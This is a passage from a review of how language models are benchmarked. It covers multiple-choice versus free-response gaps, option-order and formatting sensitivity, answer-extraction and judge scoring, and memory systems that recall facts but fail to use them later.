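| Options afterwards, letter only | As in free response | Sees the options and returns one letter |
| Options afterwards, more reasoning | As in free response | Sees the options, reasons again and chooses |
| Options only | Sees the options without the question, reasons and chooses | None |

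The letter-only configuration isn't available for most reasoning models, because they always reason before they answer. The exception is Qwen3, which lets the user switch reasoning off for the second step.

To compare the first two configurations, Raman and colleagues calculate what they call exploitation. Let A_FT be a model's accuracy in free response, A_MC its accuracy with the options first, and k the number of options. Then

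E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT · (k − 1)/k

The formula is easier to follow from the case of blind guessing. A model that picks the right option whenever it can produce the answer, and guesses blindly otherwise, scores

A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k = 1/k + A_FT · (k − 1)/k

in multiple choice. E is the model's actual multiple-choice score minus this figure, so under blind guessing it is zero.

The invented model B from the first section could produce 55% of the answers but scored 77.5% by excluding two wrong options on each of the other questions. Blind guessing on those questions would have given it a score of 0.55 + 0.45/4, or 66.25%, so E is 11.25 points. The standard correction overrated the model by 15 points, and E is smaller because it equals that excess multiplied by (k − 1)/k, which is three quarters here.

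E is a net figure, because any questions that a model gets right only in free response reduce it. It also includes anything else that lowers the free-response score, such as strict grading. For Qwen2.5-7B on the hard mathematics problems from the previous section, E is about 12 points.

Raman and colleagues found that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher with the options first than in free response. They report even larger gaps for reasoning models, but that can't be true of all of them, because OpenAI's o3 scored 77.34% in free response and so had a gap of at most about 23 points. Nearly every model also scored higher with options than it would have by guessing blindly on the questions it got wrong in free response.

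Reasoning models generally had higher values of E than the other models. Among the reasoning models, size did not predict E, and the three highest values belonged to models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. This is partly because nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with the options first, so the ones that did better in free response had less left to gain. With four options, o3's E could not have exceeded 17 points even if it had answered every multiple-choice question correctly.

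Two other factors explain some of the gap. First, a model may calculate a slightly wrong number and choose the nearest option. This explained about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, but 86% of such cases for Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model without built-in reasoning. Second, the program that compared free responses with the answer key penalised excess precision, so 2.887 would be marked wrong if the key listed 2.9. Some of the free responses marked wrong were therefore probably correct.

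Models lose much of the advantage of seeing the options first when they get the options only after reasoning and can then return only a letter. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice is a good proxy for free response when models do all their reasoning before they see the options. To check whether the options-first advantage came from more than clues in the options themselves, they subtracted each model's letter-only score from its options-first score, then subtracted how far the model had beaten chance with the question hidden. The result was positive for all but one of the models they could test this way, and it was larger for the Qwen3 models than for any of the models without built-in reasoning.

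This is fairly strong evidence that models use the question and the options together, because the calculation is biased against this conclusion. It subtracts everything a model can get from the options alone, even though clues in the options add nothing on questions the model can answer without them. It also counts a letter-only item as solved if either the free response or the letter was right.

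That second allowance was needed because some models produced the right answer and then picked the wrong letter. The reported rate of this error ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. A tester who delays the options should therefore record the free response as well as the letter. The delay doesn't achieve its purpose for models that reason again in the second step, because they can still check and eliminate options then.

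### Adding "none of the above"

A model can safely answer by elimination only if one of the options must be right. To remove that guarantee, Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". For questions with k options, they replaced the right answer in one question out of k and a random wrong answer in the rest. Chandak and colleagues point out that this kind of change makes multiple choice more like verification, because the model has to judge each option separately.

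With the question hidden, models' accuracy fell closer to chance, and the advantage of reasoning models over the others shrank from 12.6% to 5.3%. Part of this fall came from reasoning models choosing "none of the above" too often. They chose it 56% of the time, compared with 30% for the other models, and it was correct 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, they often treated the task as a trick question.

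When reasoning models answered each question before seeing any options, then reasoned again over a list that included "none of the above", most scored 2 to 15 points lower than when they had ordinary options from the start. On a four-option test, the right answer is missing from the list for only a quarter of the questions. If the whole loss fell on those questions, a 15-point drop overall would mean a 60-point drop on them.

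The size of the drop also depends on how willing a model is to reject every option. DeepSeek R1 70B chose "none of the above" 58% of the time when that answer was correct and 6% of the time when it was wrong. Raman and colleagues interpret this as selective use of the option and describe the pattern as typical of reasoning models. But in their own results, QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, chose "none of the above" about as often when it was correct (36%) as when it was wrong (37%), which is no better than choosing it at random.

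### Is using the options a flaw or a skill?

Suppose a test asks for a whole number x such that x³ − 4x = 105 and offers 3, 4, 5 and 6. A model can try each option and find that 5 fits, because 125 − 20 = 105. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) report that models frequently reached correct answers on *STEER-ME*, a benchmark of microeconomic problems, by relying on the options instead of deriving a solution. A model that tries each option in the example must still understand the equation and calculate correctly, but checking a solution is weaker evidence that it could have found one itself.

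Similarly, a model that eliminates the option "spiders eat grass" knows something about spiders, and students with partial knowledge of a subject guess in the same way. But a model that answers the entropy question by picking "0" because that option has no unit has shown no knowledge of entropy.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examined which of these strategies models use when the question is hidden. The researchers gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks and told them to use any strategy necessary. All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of the models, half from correct answers and half from wrong ones.

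The models sometimes relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, eliminated false statements, looked for what the options had in common, or guessed the missing question and answered that. They relied on superficial cues more when they chose wrongly. On ARC, when a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it chose the correct answer and 9% of the time if it didn't.

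When a model reconstructs a hidden question from its four answer options, it may be remembering the question rather than inferring it. ARC has been public since 2018, so its questions may have been in the models' training data. None of the guesses repeated the original wording, which makes plain recall less likely but doesn't rule it out. A model's written reasoning also may not show how it reached its answer. The researchers found that another model could predict the chosen option from the reasoning over 90% of the time, and that the reasoning mentioned cues they had planted, but they still treat the reasoning only as soft evidence.

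When Balepur and colleagues turned reasoning on, accuracy improved significantly in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark with the question visible, but in only 15 of 36 with the question hidden. Longer reasoning helped only slightly when the question was hidden. Raman and colleagues, by contrast, found that even their weakest reasoning model beat every non-reasoning model on options alone. However, they compared different models, while Balepur and colleagues compared each model with reasoning on and off. The advantage of reasoning models may therefore come largely from their training or from the generally greater ability of newer models, and less from the reasoning they do while answering.

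Whether to count these strategies as ability depends on what the score is for. A doctor who lists three possible diagnoses and asks which one fits the symptoms wants the model to eliminate options. But in an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations by Ouyang and colleagues, which Raman and colleagues cite, only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple choice. If the score is meant to predict free responses, knowledge that only helps to exclude wrong options inflates it, just as a missing unit does.

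### Why harder distractors do not reliably help

Test designers can try to reduce these effects by writing better wrong options, which they call distractors, or more of them. More distractors reduce the gain from blind guessing, but they reduce the gain from elimination only if the model can't exclude them. Suppose model B now faces ten options, and on each question it can't answer, it can exclude eight of the nine wrong ones. It still guesses between two and scores 77.5%, but its E rises from 11.25 to 18 points because blind guessing would now have earned it less. If it can exclude only two of the nine, it scores about 61% and E falls to about one point.

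MMLU-Pro uses this remedy, expanding MMLU's four options to ten with additional ones written by GPT-4 Turbo. When Raman and colleagues hid the questions and corrected for the number of options, nearly all the models without built-in reasoning did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, though still typically 5 to 10% above chance. Two Mistral models did better. Reasoning models often did worse on MMLU-Pro in this test too, but their corrected scores on it were still higher than the other models' scores on MMLU.

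The classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained showed the opposite change, with its corrected accuracy rising from 19% on MMLU to 34% on MMLU-Pro. This is probably because a single language model wrote most of the wrong answers in MMLU-Pro, and training lets a model learn how a particular writer's wrong answers differ from the right ones. The same classifier reached 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote the questions and all the options.

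GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to clean up the benchmark, has the same problem. Untrained models did worse on it without the question, but the trained classifier scored 93%, compared with 87% on the original. A benchmark can therefore pass a check with untrained models and still contain patterns that a model could learn from similar tests.

Repairing questions one at a time is possible but slow. Balepur and colleagues describe a question about which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. The researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, and the model switched to the bottle, a wrong answer, because it was the only item that didn't heat or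 preserve things.

A model can compare wrong options with the question even when those options give nothing away on their own. Raman and colleagues found that models shown only the options sometimes scored below chance, usually on benchmarks that began as free response and had wrong options added later. The multiple-choice version of MATH was made this way, and Qwen2.5-7B still did much better on the hardest problems when it could see the options.

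## Experiments that change wording, layout or scoring within one format

Reordering the options, changing the punctuation or reading a model's answers differently can change its multiple-choice score, even when the questions, options and correct answers stay the same. If a change of punctuation moves a score by ten points, a ten-point gap between multiple choice and free response may have little to do with whether the model was given options. If the same change also alters which model comes first, the ranking is a poor guide to how the models would rank in another format.

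### Option order and labels

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, put the correct answer to every MMLU question under the same letter and measured how accuracy changed. The table shows two of the models they tested, both now old.

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
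| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo led LLaMA 30B by 14 points in the original order but trailed by three when every correct answer was at A. No real benchmark puts all its correct answers at one letter. Averaged over the four right-hand columns, LLaMA 30B scores 53.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 67.2%, almost exactly their original scores. The bias therefore mostly cancels out of the total when a test spreads its correct answers evenly over the letters, but results on individual questions still depend partly on where the correct answer is.

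To test whether the models favoured certain letters or certain positions in the list, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that B could come first, and then removed them. With the usual labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.5 points across the four letters. Shuffling the labels left it at 5.1, and removing them cut it to 1.0, so most of its bias came from the letters. Some other models still clearly preferred certain positions without labels. Removing the labels also usually lowered accuracy.

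Counting how often a model picks each letter doesn't reveal how many of its answers depend on the order. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, explain why. Suppose a tester asks for the capital of Australia four times and rotates the four cities through the letters A to D. A model that always chooses Canberra returns each letter once. A model that always returns A chooses a different city each time. Only questions on which the chosen answer changes can make the letter counts uneven. Ok and colleagues call the share of such questions the flip rate and prove that

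standard deviation of all letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

where the positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among the flipping questions alone.

Two models can choose each letter equally often overall yet differ in how often they change their answers. In an invented example, model X changes its answer on 40% of questions, and on those it picks A 40% of the time and each other letter 20%. Model Y changes its answer on only 10% of questions, but on those it picks A 85% of the time and each other letter 5%. Over the whole test, both models pick A 31% of the time and each other letter 23%.

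Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and found that more accurate models changed their answers much less often when the options were reordered, with a Spearman correlation of −0.95. This is partly arithmetic, because a model whose answer changes must be wrong in at least one order. A model that averages 95% on four-option questions can therefore change its answer on at most 20% of them. But the correlation also held where this limit had no effect. The changes were concentrated on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities, which suggests that reordering mostly changes answers the model was unsure of.

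One common correction divides the probability of each letter by the model's general preference for that letter. This makes the model pick the letters more evenly but removes almost none of the flips. Another asks each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities for each option. This removed about a third of the flips and reduced changes in the ranking of models, but some of this improvement came from the model settling on the same wrong answer.

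Newer models also change their answers when a long list of options is reordered. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling 20 options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Rearranging only the options that the models had practically ruled out, while the leading candidates kept their places and letters, still changed 15.3% and 6.0% of answers respectively. Correcting for a bias toward certain letters or positions cannot prevent this second kind of change.

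### Layout

Seemingly trivial formatting choices, such as writing "Passage" or "PASSAGE" and following it with a colon or a line break, can also change a model's score. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only these details on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random layouts for each. The median gap between a model's best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA 2 13B. In a larger search with GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

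These gaps compare the highest-scoring layout with the lowest-scoring, so two layouts picked at random would usually differ by less. But the models' rankings also changed between layouts. When either LLaMA 2 13B or LLaMA 2 70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other model led by at least two points in another layout about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

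Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, found similar effects in questions about images. They tested seven models on five benchmarks in 48 layouts, which combined four kinds of option label, four ways of punctuating the label and three ways of separating the options. They rotated the options to cancel the effect of order. In the worst case, switching between two layouts moved LLaVA-OV from second-lowest to first place on one benchmark and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 points. The multiple-choice rankings correlated only weakly with rankings from open-ended answers.

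One cause of the variation in scores is how models split text into pieces called tokens. Some models merge an opening bracket and a letter, as in "(A", into a single token, so the question never contains the separate letter token that the model has to return. Accuracy often fell when this happened. Gemma 3 always kept the letter separate, and its scores varied least.

Rosenthal and colleagues also tested larger and newer models on one of the benchmarks. GPT-5.2 mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% across the 48 layouts and GPT-5.2 nano between 57.2% and 61.4%, so mini was ahead in every layout. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL averaged only three points more than the 7-billion-parameter version, and the smaller model scored higher in seven layouts.

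### Three ways to read an answer

Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by probability, but changing the layout affected scores even more when they required the written answer to match exactly. The scoring method therefore partly determines how much surface details affect a score.

In *first-letter scoring*, the tester shows the model the question and the lettered options, followed by "Answer:". The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The tester doesn't have the model write an answer, but instead counts whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as its choice, even if the most probable token overall was "Sure".

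In cloze scoring, the prompt leaves out the list of candidate answers, and the tester compares the log-probabilities the model assigns to them. The highest-scoring answer can depend on how the tester adjusts for length. Suppose a one-token answer has a log-probability of −2.0 and the tokens of a three-token answer have −0.9, −0.8 and −1.0, which add up to −2.7. The short answer scores higher on the sum, but the long answer scores higher on the mean per token, at −0.9 against −2.0.

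With *extraction*, the model writes its answer, sometimes after reasoning. A program then searches the text for a pattern such as "The answer is B", or a second model reads the text and reports which option the first model chose. If the program finds no match, the item counts as wrong.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared first-letter scoring with the answers that six chat models wrote. On MMLU, the disagreement rate was lowest for Mixtral 8x7B, at 9.0% of questions, and highest for Llama 2 7B, at 51.4%. On opinion-survey questions, disagreement reached 66.2%, partly because models refused to answer. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, but first-letter scoring still recorded an answer to each.

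Two scoring methods can give similar totals even when they record different answers to some questions. The first version of Mistral 7B scored 52.0% by its written answers and 51.2% by first letter, although the two methods recorded different answers to 15.1% of questions. The methods differed much more often for Llama 2 7B, which scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by first letter.

First-letter scoring can also fail when a model doesn't begin its response with an answer letter. In *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), Gemma 7B usually began by repeating the word "Answer:". It scored 30.2% on MMLU by first letter, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 50.8% by its written answers.

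The written answers were also more stable than the first letters when the options changed order. *Look at the Text* measures this with entropy, which is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and 1 if it divides its answers evenly between two. Gemma 7B's average entropy was 0.87 for first letters and 0.56 for written answers, and Llama 2 7B's was 1.04 and 0.68. Mistral 7B, which usually did begin its answers with a letter, had an entropy of 0.52 with both methods.

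### Extraction rules and written reasoning

Scoring written answers requires a reliable way to identify the answer in the text. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answer a corrected version of MMLU under four kinds of instruction. They scored the answers with a pattern-matching program, with xFinder (a model trained to extract answers) and, where possible, by first letter. The table gives average accuracy.

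| Instruction | Pattern matching | xFinder | First letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer freely | 57.8% | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| Reason first | 57.6% | 60.3% | Not possible |
| Use a fixed answer form | 57.7% | 58.0% | 57.8% |
| Follow five solved examples | 60.3% | 60.7% | 60.5% |

Reasoning before answering scored 2.3 points higher than answering in a fixed form when xFinder did the scoring. The pattern-matching program missed this benefit and scored reasoning no higher. The program found no answer in 8.2% of the responses with reasoning, compared with 0.6% of fixed-form responses.

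xFinder was closer to human readers, but reasoning made its job harder too. Cohen's κ between the larger version of xFinder and the human readers fell from 0.98 for answers in the fixed form to 0.90 for answers with reasoning. The human readers still agreed with one another at 0.97.

Molfese and colleagues then built 1,000 responses in which the reasoning supported one option and the conclusion named another. Human readers treat such responses as invalid, but the larger xFinder rejected only 1.9% of them. It also sometimes answered the question itself. On one set of science questions, when given responses that did not settle on any option, it still picked one in 67.6% of cases, and 82.3% of those picks were correct. This can give a model credit for an answer the model never gave.

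### Tasks that suit letters and tasks that suit continuations

The same models can get very different results under lettered and cloze scoring. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the two methods on eight benchmarks with 22 open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The models received no solved examples.

| Benchmark | Task | Lettered options | Cloze scoring |
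|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | Academic and professional questions | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a description continues | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | Choosing how to complete a practical task | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | Filling a gap that depends on what a word refers to | 58.1% | 65.6% |

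Nearly all the models showed this pattern. Cloze scoring puts models at a disadvantage on questions that begin "which of the following", because these make little sense without the list of options. Tasks like HellaSwag resemble the models' original training, which is to predict how a text continues, and presenting the endings as a lettered list makes them less familiar. Giving the models up to ten solved examples narrowed the gaps, but they often still did better with the format that suited the task.

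These gaps are large enough to make comparing cloze scores with other scores risky. On science questions, a low cloze score may only mean that the model needed the options in the prompt. This is another possible reason cloze scoring agreed so poorly with free response on hard mathematics problems.

Cloze scores also depend on how the answers are phrased. A model may give a correct answer a low probability because it gives a higher one to a different wording of the same answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested this with paraphrases on four open models of 70 to 120 billion parameters. Adding paraphrases of only the correct answer raised scores by 5 to 9 points. This is an upper limit on the benefit, because a fair test would also paraphrase the wrong answers.

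### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of requesting an answer. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they compared probability scoring with scoring by a judge model, which had the correct answer and read the tested model's written response.

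On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, depending on the template. Guessing would score 25%, so under some templates the probabilities probably had little to do with the answer the model would have written. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points under probability scoring and about half a point with the judge.

Rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from different templates. Only the four open models allowed probability scoring, so the first two columns are the fair comparison.

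| Benchmark | Probability scoring, four models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Switching from probability scoring to a judge also meant that the models wrote out their answers, and *Look at the Text* had already found written answers to be more stable. The improvement may therefore come largely from letting the models write. The results on MATH support this. A program that could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions graded written answers there, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's, at 0.96 for both. Testers need a grading method that recognises a correct answer in whatever form the model gives it, but that method doesn't always have to be a model judge.

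Hua and colleagues make a strong case that the largest swings in earlier work came from faulty measurement. But on GPQA Diamond, rank agreement among the four open models was only 0.50 even with the judge. It rose to 0.90 with all seven models, probably because the three commercial ones were easy to tell apart from the rest. If differences between templates act like random error, a test with rank agreement of 0.50 across templates can be expected to agree with even a perfectly reliable second format at no more than about √0.50, or 0.71. This figure is rough because it is based on only four models, but it shows how an unstable test can make two formats look less related than they are.

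Results vary more on individual questions than in total scores. Human annotators checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers came from Gemma 2 on the three multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1 mini on the other three. Gemma 2 was right every time or wrong every time on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 68% of the MATH questions. Across the six benchmarks, the figure was 73%. The paper presents this as high agreement, and a question counts as inconsistent if even one of its 12 results differs. But Gemma 2's total on ARC-Challenge was almost constant even though its result changed on 14% of the sampled questions. Researchers who measure item transfer between two formats should first measure it between two wordings of the same format, because some of the apparent loss will come from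 the wording.

A model judge can also be sensitive to wording, so using one doesn't necessarily remove the problem, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out. Hua and colleagues found nearly the same results with two different judge models on ARC-Challenge, but those judges only had to check answers against a reference, which is an easy task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges had to say which of two responses was better. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent instructions on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7 of 10. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason to vary the judge's instructions as well as the tested model's.

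### Reasoning models and newer tests

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that changing the prompt made almost no difference to the scores of models that reason before they answer. Eight such models answered 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, under three prompts. One prompt contained little more than the question, one told the model to act as an expert and follow set steps, and one asked for only a letter. No model's score changed by more than 1.5 points between prompts. Shuffling the answer options also had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

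High accuracy explains only part of this stability. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, so its result could have changed on at most 4% of the questions. The models may also have seen some of these older questions in training. But totals were also stable for two small models with much lower accuracy, 57% to 63%.

Ku's data also show that a small test can easily make a model look sensitive to the prompt when it isn't. On a separate test of 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts. On the larger set, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%.

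The results above come from questions with one correct answer. *AlienBench* (2026) instead had judges score the novelty of alien creatures that models invented. Claude Opus 5.5 gave ten responses to each wording of the request. It averaged 4.26 with the original wording and stayed within half a point of that with four rewordings, but a fifth raised its average to 6.57. In creative tasks like this one, a small change of wording may alter what the model is asked to do, so a different score isn't necessarily a measurement error.

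## Experiments on recalling information and using it later

A user who tells an assistant about a nut allergy expects it to take the allergy into account when suggesting a recipe weeks later, without a reminder. The easiest way to check whether the assistant remembers is to ask "What am I allergic to?", but this tests direct recall, whereas asking for a recipe tests delayed use. Several studies from 2026 tested both on the same facts and found that assistants often fail to use facts they can recall.

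In these experiments, the model gets the information during the test, either in the text it reads or through an external memory. Facts that a model learned in training raise different problems.

### Storing, retrieving and applying a fact

Before a fact can affect a later response, it has to be stored and then retrieved at the right moment. The model then has to apply it, which means recognising that it matters and responding accordingly.

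How this works depends on where the fact is. A model's *context* is all the text it receives at once, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. A fact in the context needs no further storage, but the model still has to pick it out from everything else there. When a conversation outgrows the context, or a new session begins with an empty one, developers can add an external memory. A program writes records of what the user said. When a new request q arrives, the program searches the stored records M and adds a few of them to the context:

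selected records = Retrieve(M, q)

response = Model(q, selected records)

The search comes first, so the program has to choose the relevant records before the model receives any of them. Most programs choose the records most similar to the request. They measure similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail when a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither the allergy record nor the request mentions almonds. The model has learned the connection, but it can't use it because the search doesn't retrieve the allergy record.

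A delay also affects a model differently than a person, because stored text doesn't fade. A month without messages makes no difference in itself, but what happens between storing the fact and using it does. More text in the context makes the fact harder to pick out, and other tasks add records that a search may return instead. Once a new session starts, the model can retrieve the fact only from an external memory.

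### Finding a sentence with and without shared words

The best-known test of retrieval from the context is *needle in a haystack*. The tester hides a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model a question about that sentence. The question often repeats words from the sentence, so the model can find it by matching words.

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, removed most of this help by writing questions that share very few words with the hidden sentence. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), which uses their benchmark, the hidden sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden to find the relevant sentence.

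*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two small open models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a question-answering test not designed to avoid shared words. Lengths are in tokens.

| Test | Model | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| QA-1 | Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 75.4% |
| NoLiMa | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 17.2% |
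| NoLiMa | Qwen3-4B | 30.6% | 4.0% |

When the text was eight times longer, the models lost 11% to 12% of their accuracy on QA-1, but 53% and 87% of their accuracy on NoLiMa. Modarressi and colleagues report that reasoning models, and models prompted to reason step by step, also do worse on NoLiMa as the text gets longer.

The two tests use different material, so shared words may not explain the whole difference. NoLiMa scores were also low at 4,000 tokens, and some of those failures may come from missing knowledge, such as where the opera house is. But one method of adjusting how Qwen2.5-7B represents positions in the text raised its score at that length from 36.7% to 56.5%. So the model probably had the knowledge for many of the questions it had failed, but didn't find the sentence.

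A model may also answer correctly by guessing the name rather than finding the sentence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to check this by requiring models to cite the sentence supporting their answer. Its hidden sentences support both one-step and two-step questions, so a tester can compare easy and hard retrieval of the same fact.

### Do search tests predict realistic tasks?

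In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared search tests with more realistic work on long texts, such as summarizing legal documents and answering questions about novels. They calculated Spearman correlations across 35 models at 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Scores on the original needle test had a correlation of at most 0.8 with scores in every realistic category. For the average score on RULER, a popular collection of harder artificial tests, the correlations were all below 0.85.

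Scores for five of the models show why the needle test was a poor predictor of scores on other tests. All scores are out of 100, but each column uses a different measure.

| Model | Needle test | Answering from retrieved passages | Ranking passages by relevance | Answering with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
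| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

Four models had perfect scores on the needle test, but their scores for answering with citations ranged from 2.4 to 44.3. The fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly on the needle test but was the best of the five at ranking passages.

Most models scored close to either 0 or 100 on the needle test, which left little variation that could predict anything. These results therefore don't show that finding information and using it are unrelated abilities. A version with several similar needles produced a wider spread of scores and predicted performance on realistic tasks better. Scores on answering questions from retrieved passages predicted it best, probably because the irrelevant passages are on related topics and so are harder to dismiss.

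A correlation of 0.8 is also useful. If scores are roughly normally distributed, only about one pair of models in five changes order between the tests. A needle test could still identify a model that can't handle long texts at all, and Yen and colleagues recommend the harder recall tests for this basic check. However, the models tested are now old. HELMET also can't show whether a model that finds a particular fact will use it, because the search tests and realistic tasks used different facts.

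### When the request doesn't resemble the fact

Li and colleagues tested recall and use on the same facts. Each of their 125 tasks has three parts: a message in which the user states a personal fact, a direct question about that fact, and an indirect request whose correct answer depends on it. In one task, the user mentions owning a cat and later asks whether lilies, many of which are poisonous to cats, would make a good centrepiece.

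They placed each message in a long series of conversations and waited 38 more sessions before asking anything. They then measured whether the system could answer the direct question, whether the fact reached the model's context after the indirect request, and whether the response took the fact into account. The table shows six memory systems and a plain similarity search, all using the same large embedding model. GPT-5-mini wrote all the answers.

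| System | Direct recall | Fact reached the model | Indirect use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100.0% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| MemoryOS | 96.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| A-RAG | 93.6% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| xMemory | 91.2% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Mem0 | 76.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Plain similarity search | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |

To check whether the indirect requests were too hard for GPT-5-mini, Li and colleagues put the relevant fact into the context along with each request. GPT-5-mini then answered 105 of the 125 requests correctly (84.0%). Most of the systems could also state the facts when asked, so they had stored them. The failure was therefore mainly in retrieval.

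Even the 16.0% for plain search overstates how often memory helped. The fact reached the model in only 8 of the 125 tasks, but 20 responses counted as correct, so at least 12 succeeded without it. For example, a recipe that warns everyone about almonds might be counted as correct by chance. A run with no memory would show how often this happens.

A-Mem recalled every fact, so its item transfer from recall to use equaled its overall rate of indirect use, 9.6%. A direct test that a system always passes can't identify which facts it will fail to use later. A user who checks an assistant's memory by asking questions could easily think it more reliable than it is.

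Better search helped only a little. A larger embedding model raised the share of tasks in which the fact reached A-Mem's context from 2.4% to 12.0%. A-RAG can search up to 15 times per request but scored only 7.2%. To find the record about the cat, it would have to connect lilies with the danger they pose to cats and then search for whether the user has a cat. A general search for anything that makes lilies dangerous wouldn't resemble that record.

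Li and colleagues then tried a much simpler design. After each session, a model updated a text file of at most 200 lines about the user, and the whole file went into the context with every request. Indirect use rose to 68.8%, with direct recall at 98.4%. MemoryOS also keeps a profile in the context, but the relevant fact reached the model in only 7.2% of tasks, so a profile isn't enough if it leaves out the important facts. Even the simple file would eventually fill up, and the model updating it would then have to predict which facts might matter later.

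The 84.0% control is an easier test than any of these because it gives the model the one relevant fact without a long history around it. The result shows that the model can make the connection, but not that it would do so when given hundreds of other facts as well.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. They started with 1,000 candidates and discarded 700 because the fact and the request were too similar. Further checks left 113, and experts wrote another 12. The benchmark therefore consists of cases in which similarity search should perform poorly. This is a sensible way to study the problem, and the selection did not use any system's results. But 16% is not an estimate of how often assistants use their memories in everyday conversation, where many requests resemble the relevant fact.

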